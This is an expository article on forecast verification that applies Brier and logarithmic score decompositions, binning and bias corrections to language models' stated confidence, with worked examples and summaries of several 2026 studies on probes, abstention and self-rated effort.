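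The stated probability *f* appears only in the calibration error. Replacing every "95%" with "12%", or with any other label, wouldn't affect resolution as long as the groups stayed the same. Resolution therefore measures informativeness. Brier had already described a series of 85 rain forecasts that were informative but poorly calibrated. It rained after 7% of the forecasts that gave a probability below 20%, and after half of those that gave 80% or more. He concluded that the forecaster could distinguish wet occasions from dry ones but needed to adjust his scale.

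### Two models and an inverted forecaster

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A's stated probability of being correct is 95% on 50 questions, of which it gets 40 right, and 85% on the other 50, of which it gets 20 right. Model B's stated probability is 60% on every question.

A's calibration error is the average of (0.95 − 0.80)² and (0.85 − 0.40)², which is 0.1125. Its resolution is the average of (0.80 − 0.60)² and (0.40 − 0.60)², which is 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so A's Brier score is 0.1125 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.3125. B's calibration error and resolution are both zero, so its score equals the uncertainty, 0.24.

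B has the better Brier score, although its reports are useless for deciding which answers to check. A's answers were right twice as often when its stated probability was 95% as when it was 85%. If a reader treats A's 95% as 80% and its 85% as 40%, the calibration error disappears and A's score falls to 0.20, which is better than B's.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2017) shows that all three terms of the decomposition can be computed from these three scores. Calibration error is how much recalibration lowers A's score (0.3125 − 0.20 = 0.1125). Resolution is how much lower the recalibrated A scores than B, which always states the base rate (0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04). Uncertainty is B's score (0.24).

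Siegert argues that the base rate is often too weak a reference, and that forecasts should have to beat whatever people would use without them. In his example of European summer temperature forecasts, resolution fell by almost half when he replaced the long-run distribution of temperatures as the reference with a prediction based on the previous summer's temperature. For a model's confidence, a stronger reference might be an outsider's estimate made from the question alone, since an outsider can also see that some questions are harder than others.

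An inverted forecaster says 0% before every right answer and 100% before every wrong one. The two groups have observed frequencies of 1 and 0, so resolution is as high as it can be, equal to the uncertainty of 0.24. Every stated probability is off by 1, so the calibration error is 1, and the Brier score is 1 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 1, the worst possible.

After recalibration, A still has a score of 0.20 because some of its 95% answers are wrong and some of its 85% answers are right. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) divides this remaining score into a part due to information the forecaster had but lost in reducing it to a stated probability, and a part due to uncertainty that no use of that information could remove. Suppose a readout of A's activations could split the 85% group into two sets of 25 questions, one with 20 right answers and the other with none. Using each set's fraction of right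 answers as the probability would lower the score from 0.20 to 0.12. The 0.08 difference would measure information that was inside the model but missing from its reports, as in the small image-reading model whose internal confidence was much more informative than its stated confidence.

### Expected calibration error and AUROC

Papers on language models often give two other figures instead of Murphy's components. The first, expected calibration error, is the average distance between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of questions in each group. For A it is half of 0.15 plus half of 0.45, or 0.30. Unlike the calibration error in the Brier score, it doesn't square the distances, but both measure only how accurate the stated probabilities are.

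AUROC measures only ranking. Pairing each of A's 60 right answers with each of its 40 wrong ones gives 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher stated probability in 1,200 pairs and the lower one in 200, and the other 1,000 pairs are tied. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 1,700 out of 2,400, or 0.71.

We get the same number by treating the stated probabilities as yes-or-no reports. At each possible threshold, probabilities at or above it count as "yes", which gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. AUROC is the area under the curve of hit rate plotted against false-alarm rate. Only one threshold separates A's answers, and there its hit rate is 40/60 and its false-alarm rate is 10/40, so its Peirce skill score is 0.42. With one threshold, AUROC is always halfway between the Peirce score and 1.

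| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1125 | 0.04 | 0.3125 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Model A, recalibrated | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Inverted forecaster | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A tester who looked only at expected calibration error would prefer B to A and couldn't distinguish B from the recalibrated A. AUROC is the same for A before and after recalibration, so it can't show that a listener shouldn't take A's original reports at face value. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) found this gap between AUROC and accuracy of the stated probabilities in two recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which had to state the probability that a biological hypothesis was true after reading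 related experimental results. Their AUROCs were 0.74 and 0.75, but neither model had a significantly better Brier score than it would have had by always saying 50%.

AUROC has the advantage of not depending on the base rate, provided that the stated probabilities for right answers and for wrong answers keep the same distributions. Its weakness as a measure of informativeness is that it always treats a higher number as more confidence. If a model gets 18 of 20 answers right at a stated probability of 20%, 4 of 40 at 50%, and 18 of 20 at 80%, its AUROC is exactly 0.5, the same as for random guessing. But its resolution is 0.16 out of a possible 0.25, and anyone who knew these frequencies would learn a great deal from its reports.

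### The logarithmic score and mutual information

Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score splits into calibration error, resolution and uncertainty. For the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, resolution is a standard quantity from information theory.

The penalty under this score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Weijs and colleagues describe the penalty as surprise. Heads on a fair coin carries one bit of surprise, and a flood that comes once in 1,000 years carries about ten.

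In a group where the model states *f* and gets a share *o* right, a listener who takes *f* at face value has an average surprise of −*o* log *f* − (1 − *o*) log(1 − *f*). A listener who knows the group's true frequency has a smaller average surprise, the entropy:

*H*(*o*) = −*o* log *o* − (1 − *o*) log(1 − *o*)

The difference between the two, averaged over all questions, is the calibration error. Before hearing any report, a listener who knows only the base rate has an average surprise of *H*(*b*), which is the uncertainty. That leaves

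resolution = *H*(*b*) − mean of *H*(*o*)

which is the definition of the mutual information between the report and the truth. It is the average number of bits by which the report reduces the uncertainty of a listener who knows how to read it.

For model A, the uncertainty is 0.971 bits. Entropy is 0.722 bits in the group with 80% right and 0.971 bits in the group with 40% right, an average of 0.846. The resolution is the difference between the uncertainty and this average, so A's reports carry 0.125 bits of information about whether its answers are right. The calibration error is 0.483 bits, and the total score is 0.483 − 0.125 + 0.971 = 1.330 bits. Weijs and colleagues call resolution "correct information" and calibration error "wrong information". In these terms, a listener who believes A's stated probabilities gets nearly four times as much wrong information as correct information.

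Like resolution in the Brier score, mutual information depends only on how the reports group the questions. A tester can calculate it for answers such as "fairly sure" and "certain" without deciding what probability each phrase stands for. The inverted forecaster also gets the maximum score, 0.971 bits.

The full logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a model assigns 100% to even one wrong answer, its average penalty becomes infinite, and later correct answers can't lower it. Language models sometimes state 100%, so testers who use the logarithmic score often cap stated probabilities at, say, 99%, and the result then depends on the cap.

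The two scores can disagree about which of two models has more resolution. But Bröcker shows that if someone could imitate the second model's reports by adding random noise to the first's, the first model has at least as much resolution on every strictly proper score. For example, a model that states 95% and 85% has at least as much resolution as a copy that swaps some of those figures at random.

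### Choosing the bins

Model A used only two probabilities, so its reports were easy to group. A model that states 83%, 84% and 87% may use each figure only a few times, so testers usually sort the reports into bins, such as 80–90%, and treat each bin as a group. The results depend on where the bins begin and end.

Suppose a tester put all of A's reports into one bin from 80% to 100%. The average stated probability is 0.90 and the observed frequency is 0.60, so the calibration error is 0.09. Resolution is zero because there is only one bin, and uncertainty is 0.24. The decomposition then gives 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33, but A's Brier score is 0.3125.

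*Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) explains the leftover. Murphy's identity holds when all the reports in a bin are the same. If they vary, one must add the variance of the stated probabilities within the bin and subtract twice their covariance with the outcomes. For A, the variance is 0.0025 and twice the covariance is 0.02, which gives 0.33 + 0.0025 − 0.02 = 0.3125. The covariance is positive because A was right more often when it reported higher probabilities, a pattern the wide bin hid.

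The leftover can be large. Stephenson and colleagues examined 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal. With few bins, the sum of the three usual components was up to 25% higher than the actual Brier score. They recommend including both extra terms in resolution, which makes resolution less sensitive to bin width. Siegert includes them in calibration error instead. For A in its single bin, the first method gives a calibration error of 0.09 and a resolution of 0.0175, while the second gives 0.0725 and zero. Researchers should therefore report which method they used.

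Treating all the reports as one bin gives a decomposition that J. F. Yates published in 1982. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Vieira, 2026) restates it. The decomposition requires no choice of bins, and it isolates the effect of overall overconfidence. For A, this effect is the square of the 30-point gap between its average stated probability and its success rate, or 0.09. Subtracting 30 points from every report would lower A's Brier score to 0.2225, which is below B's.

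Binning can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a model gives a probability of 72% on 50 questions and gets 45 right, then gives 78% on 50 more and gets 30 right. Each probability is 18 points off. In a bin from 70% to 80%, the average stated probability and the observed frequency are both 75%, so the expected calibration error is zero.

Alternatively, an algorithm can choose the groups. The CORP method sorts the questions by stated probability and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency falls as the stated probability rises, until it no longer falls anywhere. Two testers with the same data will therefore get the same groups. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) extends the method to other kinds of forecast. But the method assumes that higher reports should go with more right answers. It would merge all the inverted forecaster's reports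 into one group and give them a resolution of zero, so a tester who suspects that reports are reversed needs to check for that first.

### Resolution from pure noise

Suppose a model assigns its stated probabilities to 100 questions at random and gets half the answers right. With ten questions in each of ten bins, some bins will have seven right answers and others three, by chance. Murphy's formula counts these differences as resolution. For random reports, the average resolution is the uncertainty multiplied by (*K* − 1)/(*N* − 1), where *K* is the number of bins and *N* the number of questions. Here that is 0.25 × 9/99, or about 0.023.

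| Bins for 100 questions | Average resolution of random reports |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.023 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 50 | 0.124 |
| 100 | 0.250 |

In the last row, every question has its own bin, so each observed frequency is 0 or 1, and random reports appear to have the highest possible resolution.

This objection does not undermine Model A's resolution of 0.04, because random reports in two groups would have an average resolution of only 0.0024 at its base rate. The objection is more serious for the mathematics study by Khaitan and colleagues, where the five groups of forecasts have a resolution of 0.010 and random forecasts for the same 87 problems would average 0.004.

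Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, showed that the usual formulas overestimate calibration error and underestimate uncertainty, and that they can be wrong about resolution in either direction. To correct for this, first estimate how much luck contributes to the spread of the observed frequencies. For a bin with *n* questions, the estimate is *o*(1 − *o*)/(*n* − 1). Let *v* be the average of this over the bins, weighted by their share of the questions. The corrected components are

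- calibration error − *v*
- resolution − *v* + *b*(1 − *b*)/(*N* − 1)
- uncertainty + *b*(1 − *b*)/(*N* − 1)

The adjustments cancel, so the Brier score doesn't change. For A, *v* is 0.0041 and the other adjustment is 0.0024. Calibration error falls from 0.1125 to 0.1084, resolution falls from 0.0400 to 0.0383, and uncertainty rises from 0.2400 to 0.2424.

Uncorrected resolution is too low only when *v* is the smaller of the two adjustments, which requires nearly every bin to contain almost all right answers or almost all wrong ones. For weakly informative reports, uncorrected resolution is too high, which could lead a tester to see information that isn't there.

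Ferro and Fricker also proved that no decomposition can be completely unbiased. Their correction can't be used for a bin with only one question, because it would divide by zero. It can also make calibration error or resolution negative. For random reports, the corrected resolution must sometimes be negative in order to average zero. A corrected value therefore needs a margin of error, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) derives approximate formulas for one. A tester can also shuffle the outcomes among the questions a thousand times, recalculate resolution each time, and count how often it is at least as high as the real value.

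Mutual information has the same upward bias. Hughes and Burnett (2017), in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Disease Forecasts*, note that multiplying it by 2*N*, with natural logarithms, gives a standard test statistic called *G*². For random reports, *G*² averages about *K* − 1. With ten bins and 100 questions, reports that contain no information should therefore score about 9/200 in natural-log units, or 0.065 bits, which is half of what model A's reports contain.

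Expected calibration error is biased upward too, because chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, ten times each. Its expected calibration error will average about 0.10 over repeated sets of 100 such questions.

### Recalibrating on separate data

Model A's recalibrated score of 0.20 makes recalibration look better than it is, because the frequencies were found and tested on the same 100 questions. For the model that attached its probabilities to questions at random, replacing each report with its bin's observed frequency lowers the Brier score on the original questions from 0.25 to 0.227 on average, because chance differences between bins produce an apparent resolution of 0.023. Those differences don't carry over to new questions, where the same replacement values score about 0.273, which is worse than always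 assuming a 50% chance.

To avoid this, a tester can derive the replacement values from one set of questions and score them on another. When questions are scarce, the tester can set aside a fifth of them, derive the values from the rest, score them on the fifth set aside, and repeat until every question has been used for scoring. Closely related questions should stay in the same set. In the mathematics study, for example, a single argument solved several linked problems, so recalibrating on one of them and testing on another would not show whether the new values work on unfamiliar questions.

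Fitting a smooth curve reduces the noise because a logistic curve has only two parameters to estimate, while ten bins have ten. A rescaling of this kind removed most of the miscalibration in Igoe and colleagues' models without changing AUROC, but it required hypotheses whose truth they already knew. Training can improve both calibration and AUROC. After training on thousands of such hypotheses with a strictly proper score, a much smaller open model reached an AUROC of 0.82 and a Brier score of 0.177.

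Even frequencies from separate data can give inaccurate forecasts when conditions change. Hughes and Burnett describe a system that sorts crops into those that need treatment for a disease and those that don't. In the data used to develop it, 61% of the first group and 6% of the second had the disease. In 29 new cases, the figures were 82% and 25% because the disease was more common, with a base rate of 59% instead of about 23%. The system distinguished diseased crops from healthy ones about as well as before, with a resolution of 0.25 bits. But using the old frequencies as forecasts produced a calibration error of 0.21 bits, so they were only 0.04 bits better than forecasting the new base rate for every crop.

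## Stated confidence in five Qwen models

Research on whether language models know when they are right goes back at least to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), as Ackerman (2025) notes in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. They also trained models to predict, before attempting a question, whether they would know the answer. These predictions were still somewhat informative on unfamiliar kinds of task, but they were poorly calibrated.

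Calibration is still the main standard for judging models' confidence, but Matta, Naphade and Zou argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that it isn't enough. In an October 2026 audit, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg measured calibration and resolution separately in five Qwen2.5 models, which are small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The two measures gave opposite rankings. The researchers pre-registered the audit, fixing their hypotheses and pass rules before seeing the results. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets, three testing recall of facts and three testing mathematics, from school arithmetic to competition problems.

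### Three signals on the same questions

The audit compared three ways of estimating whether an answer is right.

The first is stated confidence. For the main comparison, the model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and Ghosh and colleagues assigned each label a fixed probability.

The second is a probe that reads the model's activations after it has processed the question but before it writes anything. Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe to predict whether the model would answer consistently if asked the question repeatedly. They did not train it on whether the answers were right.

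The third is agreement. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness, and the score depends on how many of the answers mean the same thing.

All three signals were available for 842 test questions, which came from ten of the 30 combinations of model and question set:

| Signal | Expected calibration error (10 bins) | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
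| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best calibration on both measures and the worst Brier score. The components show why. The models got 28.15% of these questions right, so the uncertainty is 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.2023, and Murphy's identity gives

- stated confidence: 0.0017 − 0.0316 + 0.2023 = 0.172
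- probe: 0.0022 − 0.0515 + 0.2023 = 0.153
- agreement: 0.0081 − 0.0637 + 0.2023 = 0.147

These match the reported Brier scores to within about 0.001, and the remainder comes from differences between reports in the same bin. Agreement has a calibration error 0.006 higher than stated confidence, but its resolution is 0.032 higher. Always stating the base rate would give a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence improves on that by 15%, the probe by 25% and agreement by 28%.

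Ghosh and colleagues had predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated signal and stated confidence the worst, but this prediction failed. Across all the test questions available for each signal, expected calibration error was between 0.036 and 0.043 for all three, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. From this result alone, the signals would seem interchangeable.

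Measuring agreement takes about ten times as much compute, because the model has to answer ten times. This may partly explain why agreement does better. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) found that DeepSeek R1-32B, a reasoning model, was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then stated its confidence. Making it reason at length before answering greatly improved its stated confidence. They suggest that sampling many answers and reasoning at length both let the model explore what it might have said.

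### Who did the calibrating

When Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases (87%). Models that get 28% of questions right and nearly always give at least 90% are not well calibrated. A model with that accuracy giving 90% on all 842 questions would have a calibration error of (0.90 − 0.28)², or 0.38, and a Brier score of 0.58.

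The matched comparison used the labels instead of the numbers, which is only part of the explanation. Ghosh and colleagues also calibrated the stated confidence they scored, separately for each combination of model and question set. In nine of the ten combinations, the calibrated probability never exceeded 0.50, whichever label the model had chosen.

They must also have recalibrated the probe, but they don't say how. The probe learned to sort questions into a more consistent and a less consistent half, so its raw output would average about 50%. Only 28% of answers were right, so without recalibration its expected calibration error could hardly have been below 0.22, but the reported value is 0.034. They probably recalibrated the agreement scores too, because on average these came within one percentage point of the recalibrated stated confidence.

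The 0.033 therefore measures how well the researchers' replacement values worked on new questions, not whether a user should take these models' stated confidence at face value.

Recalibrating each combination separately may also have inflated the resolution. Suppose a model gets 10% right on one set of questions and 46% right on another set of the same size, and its labels carry no information. Recalibration will turn every label into 10% in the first set and 46% in the second. The pooled resolution will then be 0.18², or 0.032, entirely from knowing which set each question belongs to. Stated confidence also scored 0.032 in the audit.

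There is evidence that something like this happened. The correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 before recalibration to 0.83 afterwards, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty between the combinations. The labels may therefore have contributed much less than 0.032. If the other two signals benefited in the same way, this benefit doesn't explain their lead.

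Recalibration even made the models appear underconfident. Ghosh and colleagues used 0.5 as the boundary between high and low, and counted 86 cases of "excessive hedging" (low stated confidence with high agreement) but only nine of high stated confidence with low agreement. They recognised that this imbalance was largely due to the boundary, since recalibration had pushed almost all stated confidence below 0.5.

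On recall questions, the probe worked for 11 combinations of model and question set. In nine of them, a classifier given only the words of the question predicted consistency at least as well as the probe did at the earliest layer where the probe worked. At that layer, the probe may have been detecting which questions look hard, which an outsider could also see.

### Three ways of asking

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether different ways of asking for confidence gave the same results. Besides asking for the number and the label, they let the model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. They decided in advance to count the formats as measuring the same thing only if their rank correlations were at least 0.60.

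| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.07 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.25 |

Under this scoring, answering scores higher on average than passing if the chance of being right is above two thirds. A model that is really 90% sure should always answer. When the models stated a confidence of 90 or more, they still passed 27% of the time.

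These correlations are low partly for statistical reasons. If nearly every number is 90 or above, there is little variation left to correlate with anything, and a choice between two options is a coarse measure. The correlations don't prove that the models lack an internal estimate of their chances of being right, but they do undermine the idea that a researcher can ask for "the model's confidence" in any convenient way and get roughly the same quantity. Each result applies to one model and one way of asking, so a recalibration table made for the labels may not work for the numbers. The 7-billion-parameter base model, which had no training to follow instructions, used almost only "certain" and "no idea", so Ghosh and colleagues had to exclude its labels.

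### Teaching a model to state what a probe can read

A month earlier, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, had compared a probe with stated confidence without recalibrating the latter. They gave two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, 1,000 questions from each of four sets of factual questions, and sampled ten answers to each question. Their probe read the activations just before the answer. Unlike the one in the Qwen audit, it learned to predict whether the answer was right, using 10,000 separate questions from one of the four sets, TriviaQA. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, with stated confidence first and the probe second in each column:

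| Question set | Share right | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.052 / 0.001 | 0.059 / 0.116 | 0.184 / 0.081 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.297 / 0.000 | 0.040 / 0.098 | 0.455 / 0.097 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.207 / 0.009 | 0.023 / 0.077 | 0.416 / 0.177 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.480 / 0.019 | 0.001 / 0.004 | 0.532 / 0.076 |

The probe did better than the stated confidence on both components in every set, and the same was true for the other model, Ministral-3-8B. The comparison of calibration errors is a little unfair, because the probe was trained on thousands of marked answers and the stated confidence was not. When Xi and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence on TriviaQA, its expected calibration error there fell from 0.178 to 0.013, about the same as the probe's, but its AUROC stayed at 0.825, compared with 0.948 for the probe. The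 recalibration also transferred badly to the other three sets, where the model was right much less often and the average expected calibration error was still 0.274.

Neither signal was much use on SimpleQA. Always stating the model's 7% success rate would have given a Brier score of about 0.06 (the uncertainty term), which is better than the probe's 0.076.

Users of a commercial model usually can't read its activations, so Xi and colleagues tried to train the model to state the probe's estimate itself. They had the model answer each training question 20 times and used the probe to score each attempt. Then they replaced the model's stated confidence, both in its reasoning and after its answer, with the probe's score. In one example, the model wrongly named York as the first British European City of Culture (it was Glasgow), with a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 66, so they changed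 every 85 to 66. A second language model discarded attempts in which the wording no longer fitted the number, such as "definitely true" next to 35. Xi and colleagues then trained the base version of the model on 10,000 of the remaining edited attempts.

On the three question sets not used in training, the reports became more accurate (expected calibration error fell from 0.542 to 0.113) and more informative (AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783). Training on the same texts with the original numbers left the calibration error at 0.522, nearly as high as before, so the new numbers were responsible for the better calibration.

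A more obvious approach is to replace the stated confidence with the model's actual success rate over the 20 attempts. The success rate estimates the model's chances on the training questions more closely than the probe does, but using it produced a worse student, with an expected calibration error of 0.227. Xi and colleagues think the student can learn the probe's ranking of questions because the ranking comes from information in the model's own activations. The success rates also vary in ways the activations don't reflect, and the student can only memorise that variation question by question. A rival method, ConfTuner, which trains the final confidence directly on the Brier score, ranked answers to unfamiliar questions better (AUROC 0.815) but was slightly less well calibrated.

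The training also made the model's confidence more coherent, which Matta and colleagues consider a separate requirement from calibration. Probabilities for mutually exclusive answers shouldn't add up to more than 1. Their sum exceeded 2 on a third of questions before training and on 13% after.

The trained model may simply have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, which could explain these results without it consulting its activations when it states a number. The probe was mostly good at telling questions the model could answer from questions it couldn't. Given several answers to the same question, it ranked a right one above a wrong one only about 65% of the time. It also failed on settled misconceptions, with an average score of still 0.67 when the model chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question however the options were ordered.

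### Whether models act on the confidence they state

A model's stated confidence might predict what it will do next well, even if it poorly predicts whether its answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. He then asked them, without advance notice, whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

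Kumaran recognises that the gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If the model withheld every answer whose stated confidence fell below some threshold, stated confidence would predict the decision perfectly but correctness only roughly. To rule this out, he used the probability that the model's output gave to its chosen answer, which was the best available predictor of correctness in the four models that don't reason before answering. He removed from stated confidence everything it shared with this probability. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, what remained should have been noise, but it still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) and not correctness (0.49).

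The test depends on how well the output probability captures the model's evidence. It does so less well in reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than the output probability in four of seven comparisons. But the activations also support the test's result. In Gemma 4, a probe reading the activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.66. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) likewise found that three open models encode stated confidence and the likelihood of being right along unrelated directions.

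This would explain why stated confidence does so badly in the table above. A self-report is informative only relative to a particular ground truth, and stated confidence may be more informative about whether the model will stand by its answer than about whether the answer is right.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed that something like confidence does cause such decisions. They found a direction in Gemma 3's activations that separated questions with high and low output probabilities. Pushing the activations one way along it made the model decline 66.5% of questions, and pushing them the other way reduced that to 7%. In all four models they tested, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after controlling for output probability.

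Yet models can decline the questions they are least certain about and still decline far too few. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10 points, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 10/11, or 91%. With a penalty of 100, the chance has to be above 99%. The models still answered almost every question. On a very hard set of expert questions, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 stated an average confidence of 76%, but at penalties of 10 or more, only 12% of its decisions to answer or abstain matched what its stated confidence called for.

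Wang and colleagues then let a simple program decide whether to answer, using the model's stated confidence and the known penalty. This improved every model's score, in DeepSeek's case from −0.61 to −0.03 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. They take this as a sign that the confidence is often useful even though the models don't use it. The scores don't quite support that, because all ten models still finished below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. The program may have helped just by making the models answer less often.

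Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity from the threshold for saying yes, and this distinction reconciles the two sets of results. Stated confidence partly predicts which answers a model will withhold first, but mentioning a penalty doesn't make the model move its threshold. Stating the threshold outright works better. When Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given percentage, the models abstained more as the percentage rose, although Gemma 3 did so only after the researchers reworded the instruction.

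Ackerman adapted a method from animal experiments that doesn't rely on stated confidence. In his game, a model could answer each question itself or hand it to a teammate whose record it had seen. Many of the 17 models tended to keep the questions they could answer, but the effect was weak. After he controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, the correlation between ability and choice never exceeded 0.3. So the problem with stated confidence can't only be that models express it badly in words.

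### Larger and newer models

The five Qwen models are small and old, so their results may say little about the best current systems. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, reported calibration and discrimination separately for two frontier models from earlier in 2026. These are the scores for the confidence the models stated after answering:

| Model | Questions | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
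|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.194 | 0.606 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.315 | 0.751 | 0.330 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic puzzles | 0.286 | 0.690 | 0.313 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.077 | 0.703 | 0.114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.108 | 0.791 | 0.140 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic puzzles | 0.472 | 0.695 | 0.456 |

Here too, models' calibration varied separately from how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 separated its right answers from its wrong ones about equally well on trivia and logic puzzles, but its expected calibration error was six times as high on the puzzles. GPT-5.4 was better calibrated on trivia than on mathematics, but worse on trivia at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

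Kale also asked for confidence before the models attempted each question. On mathematics, Claude's advance estimates were no better than chance at separating the questions it got right from those it got wrong (AUROC 0.500). Seeing its own solution raised that to 0.791. On the logic puzzles, seeing its solution made its confidence worse by both measures. More reasoning doesn't reliably improve confidence estimates either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five frontier models on questions about future events. A version of GPT-5.2 set to reason at length had an expected calibration error of 0.395, compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5. Only one of the five models had a better Brier score than always stating the base rate would give.

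Neither Kale's study nor the one by Igoe and colleagues, which covered the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, includes the strongest models of late 2026. The closest result for a GPT-6 model comes from *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026). GPT-6 Luna Decisions had an AUROC of 0.895 and a Brier score of 0.071, and only 26 of the 979 answers it gave a probability of at least 90% were wrong. However, those probabilities came directly from the model's output rather than from asking it how sure it was, so the result doesn't show whether its stated confidence would do as well.

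## Ratings of effort, mood and personality

A tester can check a stated confidence of 70% against how often such answers turn out to be right, but can't measure the accuracy of a rating like "Effort: 7 out of 10", because the scale has no unit and nothing would make 7 correct and 6 a mistake. The rating can still be informative if, for example, the model fails more often after saying 7 than after saying 3. A listener could then use it to predict failures without knowing what a 7 means.

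To test this, a researcher has to choose something for the rating to predict. One 2026 study chose whether the model's answer was right, another chose a readout of its activations, and a third chose the judgement of human observers. The ratings predicted whether answers were right well, but predicted the other two badly.

### Effort and ability as predictors of failure

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 38 tasks, from unscrambling words and finding checkmate in one move to expert-level exam questions. After each answer, the model rated its effort, understanding and ability from 1 to 10. It also rated three emotional qualities (pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to its goals) and, last, its confidence. The researchers deliberately left the terms undefined.

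They then calculated how well each rating separated right answers from wrong ones, reversing the effort scale because more effort should go with a lower chance of success. For most models, confidence was not the best predictor. Effort or ability usually was. The table shows how far the best rating's AUROC exceeded that of confidence, in percentage points:

| Models | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
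|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| Open | 8.4 | 8.9 |

Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results can't produce a loss, so the gains are slightly overstated. But little of the gain is due to chance, because each model answered roughly 3,200 questions at each level of difficulty.

A more serious worry is that the tasks were so varied that the ratings might only reflect differences between subjects. A model could rate mathematics as more effortful than trivia and also fail at it more often, a pattern an outsider could have guessed. However, effort was also most often the best predictor of failure within single subject areas. The effort and ability ratings still largely predicted failure after Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for the length of the question and response, and for difficulty ratings from an outside source. Larger models reported less effort than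 smaller ones on the same tasks, so the ratings depend on the model as well as the task. The researchers don't claim that this is introspection, since a model might have learned which kinds of question tend to be easy.

Ratings of effort did best on tasks that require reasoning, while ratings of confidence and ability more often did best on recall. This is plausible, because trying harder doesn't help anyone recall a fact they never learned.

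The study shows that the ratings labelled "effort" are informative about failure, but not that they measure effort. They correlated only weakly with how much the model writes, which is the most obvious outward sign of effort.

Combining the ratings helps only if someone knows how much weight to give each one. A plain average of all seven had a lower AUROC than confidence alone, by about 0.10 on hard tasks. A program that learned the weights from marked answers had a higher AUROC than confidence alone, by 0.11 for proprietary models and 0.17 for open ones.

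### Turning a rating into a probability

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also split the Brier score into calibration error and resolution. Effort had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution on both standard and hard tasks. Ability came second overall, with high resolution and moderate calibration error. Confidence had reasonable resolution but much higher calibration error.

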